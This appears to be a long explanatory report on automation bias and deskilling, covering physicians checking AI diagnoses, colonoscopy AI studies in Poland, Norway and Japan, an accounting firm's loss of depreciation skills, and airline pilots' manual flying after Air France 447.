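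The researchers call their results initial evidence. They tested a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38 percent of the participants were still in training. A physician in a hospital would also have the patient's history, perhaps an ultrasound scan, and colleagues who use the same software. The failure was also far more abrupt than most real ones, which should have made it easier to notice, so even more people might miss a slow decline. Neely doubts that a claims assessor or junior lawyer who approves an AI's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment.

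### Committing to an answer first

The experiment also tested a remedy, which was to have one group of physicians form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. They did no better than the group that saw the AI's answer first, and in the last block they scored 52 percent against that group's 65 percent. With so few physicians, chance could account for much of this gap. The result is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it is a reason not to expect a large benefit.

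Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision so that they reason more carefully. The idea came from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives as examples checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

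Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They argued that people rarely study each recommendation and instead decide whether to follow the machine based on their general opinion of how good it is. An explanation of the machine's reasoning may not help, because people can take the mere presence of one as a sign of competence. People who answer first can compare their answer with the machine's, and a disagreement may make them curious about the reason. Answering first also prevents anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little.

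They tested this with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others had one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

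| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The share of correct answers when the AI was wrong more than tripled with forcing, but people with no AI still did far better on those meals. Forcing made no significant difference over all meals. This may be because people who relied less on bad advice also made less use of good advice, as the last row (calculated from the other two) suggests.

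The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than the other two. Participants also tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they used the designs they liked and trusted less, which is a problem for any organisation that hopes staff will keep using such a design voluntarily. On a stricter measure, which also required participants to choose the best replacement ingredient, only those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited significantly.

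Later trials have produced mixed results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked members of the public to judge defendants' guilt from witness testimony. In the first experiment, with 150 people, the AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Across both experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before judging the case themselves. By contrast, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

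A trial with doctors found no clear advantage to seeing an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 clinicians on difficult written cases, using a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses with them. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who answered first, then saw its opinion and revised their answers, scored 82 percent. The 3-point difference was not significant (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI was usually right, so the trial mostly measured how well people take good advice.

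It also exposed a flaw in the judge-first arrangement. Clinicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. An organisation that wants two independent opinions has to ensure that neither the person nor the AI sees the other's answer before answering.

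Judging first may have failed to help with heart sounds for several reasons. Judging first protects people only if their first answer is good. Most adults can recognise the starchy food on a plate, but a trainee who is unsure what they heard may give a wrong answer first, or give a right one and then abandon it. Checking the AI's answer is also hard work, because the physician has to listen again and in effect repeat the whole task. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone. The same may apply to forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* points out that extra steps can also add enough mental load to reduce performance.

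Another reason is that cognitive forcing deals with one case at a time. To realise that a system has broken down, a physician has to remember how often its answers have recently differed from their own, and suspect the system rather than themselves.

Even immediate feedback may not be enough for people to notice that an AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, since 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome straight after deciding whether to treat. They still gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56 percent of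 the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct figure was 50 for both.

The physicians' decisions helped to hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 65 percent of the first group would recover and about 48 percent of the second. The labels would appear to predict recovery, although the difference came from the treatment physicians withheld. A checker who acts on a machine's advice can thus produce evidence that the advice was right.

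A warning about the particular case may work better than a general prompt to think. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average assessment of three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the trial had far more errors than a usable product would. Such a warning can also help only if the models behind it do not make the same mistake as the AI they rate.

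### When the machine is better than its checker

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Critics argue that this can make decisions worse, because a human reviewer adds "noise rather than signal" when an AI consistently outperforms people at a task (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*).

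The objection starts from a case where a doctor and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions and the AI is right more often. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and more often it is the AI. A doctor who always insists on his or her own answer therefore makes the final answers less accurate than the AI's alone. To improve on the AI, the doctor has to overrule it mainly when it is wrong.

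People often fail to do this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

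The result depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair outperformed both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for several tasks. People identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

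These averages are an uncertain guide to current systems. Results varied widely between experiments, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers. In more than 95 percent of the arrangements, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to count as evidence.

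In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, 16 points above the median for the doctors using it.

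Goh and colleagues warn against using this result to justify diagnosis without a doctor. Clinicians had selected and summarised the information in the cases, so the trial did not test whether an AI could interview a patient or decide what to record. The researchers had also carefully developed the instructions they gave GPT-4, whereas the physicians wrote their own, so some of the gap may reflect the physicians' inexperience with the tool rather than a tendency to reject good advice.

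Newer trials suggest that better arrangements can narrow the gap. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians scored 75 percent without AI and 82 or 85 percent with it. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 percent (the preprint gives both figures), which was not significantly better than the clinicians who used it. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, though they took about two minutes longer per case. Neither trial showed that doctors improved the AI's work.

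Whether they could do so depends partly on what evidence they have that the AI lacks. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this mathematically. The most accurate choice may be the person and the AI together, the person alone or the AI alone, depending on how capable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. A doctor who examines the patient has much more to add than one who only hears the same recording as the AI. In the paper's data, AI assistance raised workers' accuracy by 21 points, even though they gave the AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

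### Average accuracy and sudden failure

The heart-sounds experiment supports the objection only while the AI works well. When the AI was 90 percent reliable, the physicians who used it were right about 81 percent of the time, so they would have scored about 9 points higher by accepting all its answers. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so accepting all its answers would have given them a score of 0 percent instead of the 58 percent they achieved.

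Suppose the AI is always in one of these two states and every error costs the same. The physicians improve average accuracy only if the AI is in its failed state for more than about 13 percent of cases (9 ÷ 67). With a steady flow of patients, that is about seven weeks a year, and no hospital would knowingly keep an AI that failed that often. If the only aim is the highest average accuracy, a reliable AI that outperforms its checkers should work without them.

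Average accuracy, however, does not measure how well people notice a sudden failure. Most of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis compared average performance, and a machine can have an excellent average until somebody installs a faulty update. A person who recognises the fault on the first day can protect every later patient by having the system switched off. Comparing scores on a fixed set of cases leaves out that benefit, because each correction affects only one patient.

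Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes measuring the effect of AI failures separately. For cases where the AI is wrong, Liu subtracts the share people answered correctly before seeing its advice from the share they answered correctly afterwards. Zero means that bad advice did no net harm. A rough version of this calculation for the meal experiment gives −41 points when people saw the suggestion at once (8 − 49) and −22 points with forcing (27 − 49). It is rough because the 49 comes from a separate group who worked without AI, whereas Liu's method compares each person's answers before and after the advice.

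Liu reanalysed five earlier studies and found that resisting bad advice is different from using AI well in general. In a study about art, people who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. In a study of logical reasoning, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance but did not improve their results when the AI was unreliable. When researchers reduced the quality of an AI that advised people on chess, the players' performance fell sharply and recovered only partly over the next ten trials.

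But the reply justifies a human checker only if that person notices failures, and in the heart-sounds experiment just one physician in eight reported the failure without being asked. If 20 people in a department used the same system and each had a 12.5 percent chance of reporting a failure, independently of the others, at least one would report it 93 percent of the time (1 − 0.875²⁰). The real figure would be lower, because colleagues probably miss a failure for similar reasons. The department would also need somebody to collect the reports and separate them from ordinary complaints.

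The researchers recommend that organisations look across thousands of decisions for patterns that no single reviewer can see. Their own results show how this could work. When the AI was right on 90 percent of cases and the physicians on 81 percent, both must have been right on at least 71 percent, so the physicians overruled the AI on at most 29 percent. In the last block, they overruled it on at least 58 percent. A hospital tracking the override rate would have seen it at least double, and could have realised that something was wrong even though most of the physicians never said so. This works only while people still overrule the AI, so Neely would also plant known errors to measure how often reviewers catch them.

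Organisations could also take people out of routine approval and have them audit the results. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price that developers test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians, and that experts check random samples once it is in use. In a sample of 20 cases, a system that is 90 percent reliable would make about two errors, and one that has dropped to 60 percent would make about eight. An expert could spot that difference quickly, but would need to establish the right answer without the AI, for example with an ultrasound scan of the heart. The hospital would also have to sample often enough to limit the harm between checks.

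## Colonoscopy and an accounting firm: what happens to skill when a machine takes over

An expert who audits an AI system has to be able to find the right answer without it. Colonoscopy is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured whether experts lose that ability after they start working with AI, and the results conflict. The loss was clearer at an accounting firm that had automated one task for seven years, although nobody measured it.

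### The adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel, then looks for growths called polyps while slowly pulling the camera back. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and removing them helps prevent it. The AI software analyses the video as it plays and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether each box marks a real polyp, and also has to find the polyps the software misses.

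The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor has missed, but if two doctors see similar patients, the one with the lower rate has probably missed more. A laboratory examines the tissue, so doctors cannot raise their rate by removing harmless polyps. Higher rates are also associated with better protection against bowel cancer. Most checking jobs do not routinely produce such a measure of unaided skill.

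The rate has limits. A patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, so the rate doesn't show whether the doctor kept looking after finding the first. It also depends heavily on who the patients are. In the Polish study described below, doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 percent of younger ones.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the software raised the rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. Results in everyday practice have been less consistent. At Zhou's own hospital, a three-month trial found no significant difference, and the unit did not keep the software.

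### Poland: fewer adenomas found without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial in which the software switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors still did about half of their colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before AI arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after that, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

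The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. After AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4 percent. The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of these patients.

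Budzyń and colleagues also give the result as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma divided by the number in whom they did not. They were 226 ÷ 569 before AI and 145 ÷ 503 after, a ratio of 0.73. After adjustment for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, the ratio was 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so the odds were 31 percent lower after AI.

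The rate fell at all four centres. Among the five women doctors it fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, and among the 14 men from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. The five women accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues mention two explanations: doctors who find more have more room to decline, and an unusually high rate over three months tends to drift back towards the average by itself.

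The study gives no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before AI was introduced and 0.063 after, and cancers in six patients before and eight after. Those numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

### Other explanations for the fall

The patients changed between the two periods. The share of women fell from 62.0 to 54.6 percent, which should have raised the detection rate, and the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for both, although for age they only divided patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over. They did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases.

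Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. People who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the records don't show. Zhou considers such differences between patients a major concern. She adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the unaided patients in the second period were randomly assigned.

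The results with the software switched on strengthen this doubt. With AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3 percent, which is more than they found without it in the same months but less than they had found before the software was introduced. In an earlier randomised trial, this software raised detection by about a fifth, so if the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been around 34 percent. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas even with the software's help, or the patients may have had fewer of them. The figures fit both explanations.

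Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that many trials of the software may exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group may have used AI on other patients, which could have made them worse without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI. Even so, a hospital that compared only the two rates from the same months, 25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without it, would have concluded that AI was helping and would not have noticed that both were below the old rate.

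The study also has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Doctors who hurried through their unaided examinations would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

These doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to find polyps so quickly. They had decades of experience, the second period lasted only about three months, and they still did 47 percent of their examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI made them "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they worked without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the image when the software was on. Someone used to waiting for a box might keep looking passively even when no box will appear. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and extra practice might not fix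 it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result as "skill reallocation" in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the study. If software reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort on that and more on exposing every part of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a polyp. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the study has no data on whether these doctors got better at anything else.

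In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov raised concerns about sessile serrated lesions, another kind of polyp that can lead to cancer. The Polish detection rate leaves these out. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues agreed that any loss could be larger for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

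### Norway and Japan: no lasting decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Together they did 5,013. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

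The Norwegian researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, instead of using the adenoma detection rate. Norway's national registry uses the polyp measure because it does not require a laboratory result.

| Doctors | What they had to find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | An adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
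| Norway, 6 experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software (odds ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). Pedersen and colleagues had expected this gain to last after they took the software away, but it did not. Once the analysis allowed for who did each examination, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03, or almost no change. The 36.3 percent in the table looks like a partial gain because three of the doctors with lower starting rates did only 17, 25 and 14 colonoscopies in the last phase, so doctors who had always found more polyps did most of the examinations.

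The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly with the software or after its removal. Three of the six finished with a higher rate than at the start, and three with a lower one. One doctor went from 36.1 to 28.5 percent and another from 14.3 to 27.7 percent, but the second did only 47 colonoscopies in the last phase. With so few examinations, chance could account for much of these changes.

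The experienced doctors may still have lost some skill. For them, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their rate would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large a fall as in Poland. The difference between the two results could also be due to chance, since a rough test comparing 0.93 with Poland's 0.69 gives a *p*-value of about 0.07.

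Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had the software, and the centre divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics and analysed 4,712 of them. For each group of doctors, they kept a running total that rose or fell depending on whether each examination found an adenoma. A lasting change in performance would change the slope of this total.

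Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before AI was introduced got better at finding them over the three years, even in rooms without it. Doctors with lower rates did not change significantly without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes this as evidence against deskilling, but notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software among its researchers. It also describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, although all the Polish doctors were highly experienced.

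### Why the results differ

Pedersen and colleagues think the pattern of AI use matters most. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI throughout the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it before their last phase. Any bad habit the Norwegian doctors had formed could have faded over the following months, and an average over the whole phase would hide a dip at the beginning. But the Japanese doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period, and their unaided results did not fall, so the pattern of use can't be the whole explanation unless the decline lasts only a few months or ordinary learning over three years made up for it. Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may improve or get worse over such a long time for reasons unrelated to AI.

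The choice of measure could also matter. If doctors mostly began to miss very small adenomas, the Polish rate would fall but the Norwegian one would hardly change, because it ignores polyps under 5 millimetres. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland is consistent with this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which the software mainly helped doctors find small adenomas, so these may also be the ones doctors leave to the software. The Norwegian measure also relies on doctors estimating polyp size by eye, and their estimates vary considerably.

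The doctors may also have relied on the software to different degrees. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with it than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who largely ignored the software would have little reason to get worse without it.

All three studies have many patients but few doctors. Poland's 1,443 unaided examinations average about 76 per doctor across both periods, too few to show which doctors got worse. The Norwegian total averages about 386 per doctor, but that study had only 13 doctors. Another thousand patients would do little to help predict how the next doctor will respond to AI.

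A decisive study would randomly assign doctors to start using AI or to carry on without it, and measure both groups' unaided work over the same months. This would separate the effect of AI from changes in patients, workload and the doctors' own experience. The AI group would need unaided sessions at set intervals, both while they used the software and after it was removed. The researchers would record withdrawal times and count small adenomas, larger polyps and serrated lesions separately. They would also need far more examinations. By the usual formula, they would need about 820 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, and about 3,400 to detect a fall half that size. Both numbers would be higher after accounting for the similarity between results from the same doctor.

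Without such a study, the evidence does not show that experienced doctors lose lasting skill after a few months of using AI. But it does give hospitals a reason to check how their doctors perform without AI.

### An accounting firm that stopped following the calculations

The doctors in these studies kept doing part of their work unaided, or went back to it fairly soon. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes people who gave up a task almost completely for seven years. They worked at an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, which the paper calls AccComp. The researchers were asking about automation in general when, in 2016, three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that software used to do. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, mostly at AccComp but also at the company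 that made the software.

The task was to track clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. A company spreads the cost of a fixed asset over several years, and each year's share is called depreciation. In AccComp's country, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount on its tax forms. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, and in the first year the company deducts €10,000 in its accounts and €25,000 for tax. An accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward until the two sets of figures match again. If the accountants neglect such differences for several years, it becomes hard to find where a mismatch began. The official rules give little practical guidance, so people learn the work mainly by doing it.

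From 2008, software did most of this. The accountants entered each asset's cost and chose a depreciation method. The software then calculated the depreciation and produced reports for the accounts, the auditors and the tax office, laid out like the official tax form. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. The software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, so the accountants could have traced every result. It also had a built-in function that explained the calculations. The firm appointed one accountant to attend outside training and pass on what they learned.

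The accountants gradually stopped following the calculations and rarely opened the software's explanations. One often stopped listening during internal training because the software already took care of the rules. They sent the software's reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office had questions, another accountant copied the software's suggested answers into her replies. The software hardly ever made a mistake, so none of this caused visible harm.

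In 2015, the firm's managers decided to move everything to one central accounting system, which had no functions for fixed assets. They did not fully realise how much the old software did or how much the accountants had come to depend on it. The accountants had to go back to calculating depreciation in spreadsheets. The colleague responsible for keeping up with the rules was unhappy with the decision and soon left.

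In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila says the firm discovered the problem only when a client found errors in reports that the accountants had prepared by hand. The staff did not know enough to correct the errors, so the firm had to pay the maker of the discarded software to do it. The accountants then relearned the task by doing it. One said that checking the tax figures in a spreadsheet was "painstaking" but made the whole process clear to her again. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier conference paper on the removal of accounting software, uses the term "latent deskilling" for a loss of skill that stays hidden until the system is gone.

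### How the cycle reinforced itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with "shifting the burden", a pattern from system dynamics, the study of how causes and effects feed back into each other. People can make a tedious task easier by doing it attentively until they are good at it, which takes a long time, or by handing it to a machine, which helps immediately. But people who see the machine get everything right stop paying attention. Their skill fades, so the task would be harder to do by hand, and they have even more reason to leave it to the machine.

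At AccComp, managers and the software helped keep the cycle going. The software gave the accountants time for other work, so the firm got more done with the same number of people. Managers would have had to give up some of that gain to have anyone practise by hand. The software also removed most of the errors that used to bring questions from the tax office, so accountants had to explain their figures less often. Nobody had a reason to test the accountants' knowledge, so neither they nor their managers could see it fading.

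Relying on a machine does not have to start this cycle. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that people can hand over a great deal of work and still closely examine what the machine does. AccComp's accountants had the explanations and training to do this, but nothing in their daily work required them to use either.

The evidence that the accountants lost skill is incomplete. The researchers interviewed people after the event but did not test their skills, and nobody compared the errors of 2015 with those the same accountants had made before 2008. Some of the trouble may have come from poorer tools and from the departure of the colleague who knew the rules best. Two of the accountants had joined at around the time the software arrived, so they may never have acquired some of the skills they seemed to have lost, a problem that also affects junior programmers. Still, lack of practice is a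 much more plausible cause here than in Poland, because the accountants had done hardly any of the difficult work themselves for seven years, while the Polish doctors had decades of experience and still did almost half of their examinations unaided.

It is also unclear whether the firm lost more than it gained from the software. It saved seven years of tedious work but later had to make corrections and relearn skills, and the researchers give no figures for the savings or the losses. One manager still thought the software had been highly beneficial and said that complacency had caught his team off guard.

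### Measuring unaided skill while the machine still works

The hospitals could find out how their doctors performed without AI because they had records and the AI was sometimes off. AccComp saw only what its accountants and the software produced together.

A hospital that uses AI for every patient also can't measure how well its doctors perform without it. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore want hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators and to schedule sessions with the AI off. If the software improves detection, patients in those sessions will do slightly worse. However, Budzyń and colleagues note in their reply that many observational studies have found no improvement.

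A single hospital would also need to combine many months of results, or pool them with other hospitals, before drawing conclusions. Before they introduced AI, the Polish centres each contributed about 66 colonoscopies a month to the study. With so few, chance alone can move a rate of 28 percent by 11 points in either direction. Even over the full study period, the 8.4-point fall at one centre had a confidence interval that ran from a fall of 17.4 points to a rise of 0.6.

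An accounting firm could measure unaided skill more easily. Every three months, each accountant could work out one client's depreciation by hand and compare the result with the software's. Because the software is nearly always right, its result can serve as the answer key, and the client still gets the correct report if the accountant makes a mistake. A difference would usually point to a gap in the accountant's knowledge and occasionally to a fault in the software. The exercises would also give accountants some practice to help keep up their skills, which is why airlines require pilots to practise.

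A firm that decides a skill is no longer worth keeping needs someone outside who can do the work when the software fails, and it should stop counting its own staff as a check on the results. AccComp could not simply make that choice, because its accountants remained legally responsible for the reports. Before removing the software, it could at least have had them prepare one month's reports by hand. The firm would then have found the errors itself, by comparing those reports with the software's correct figures.

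## Airline pilots: required practice without the automation

Federal rules require US airlines to train their pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, whereas the accounting firm could let its staff stop practising. The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows the danger of a crew having to take over without the right training.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet, and the captain had been out of the cockpit for eight minutes, when ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers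 switched to a back-up mode with less protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

The two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, work out what had failed and find the right procedure. The inputs of the pilot at the controls destabilised the flight path, and neither co-pilot connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. The aircraft had stalled by the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

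A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The cockpit did not directly display the angle at which the wings met the air, which would have been the clearest sign of the stall.

The co-pilots of Air France 447 had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012). FlightGlobal reports that the BEA attributed the excessive control inputs to shock when the autopilot disconnected, made worse by this lack of training.

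The accident is therefore weak evidence of deskilling, because nobody had taught the pilots the skill they lacked. Deficient probes also contributed. Airbus and Air France already knew about the deficiency and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash. The BEA's 41 recommendations covered cockpit design, simulators and the oversight of airlines as well as training.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

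In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to find out which skills pilots keep when automation does most of the flying. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying experience. The researchers removed the automation in stages. The pilots first used the autopilot, then moved the controls themselves while following the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Finally, they flew from the basic instruments alone.

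The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. As they approached the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in one of 48 assignments with the autopilot, and in five of 48 in each of the two manual conditions. They had more trouble when breaking off a landing and climbing away. According to the paper's table, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it, though the paper's text reverses the two conditions. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

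The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally keeps track of the route. Nearly all of them could still tune the older radio navigation equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking it off. Only one pilot made none of the errors that the researchers were counting.

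Casner told Inside Science that this is difficult because pilots have to build a mental picture of where they are and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly switching off the system that would have warned about them. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Strayed from altitude or heading, or triggered a stall warning |
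|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed readings were false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The third fault, a blocked airspeed system, resembled the one on Flight 447. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots solved the problem after at most two warnings, but the other half had between 4 and 13.

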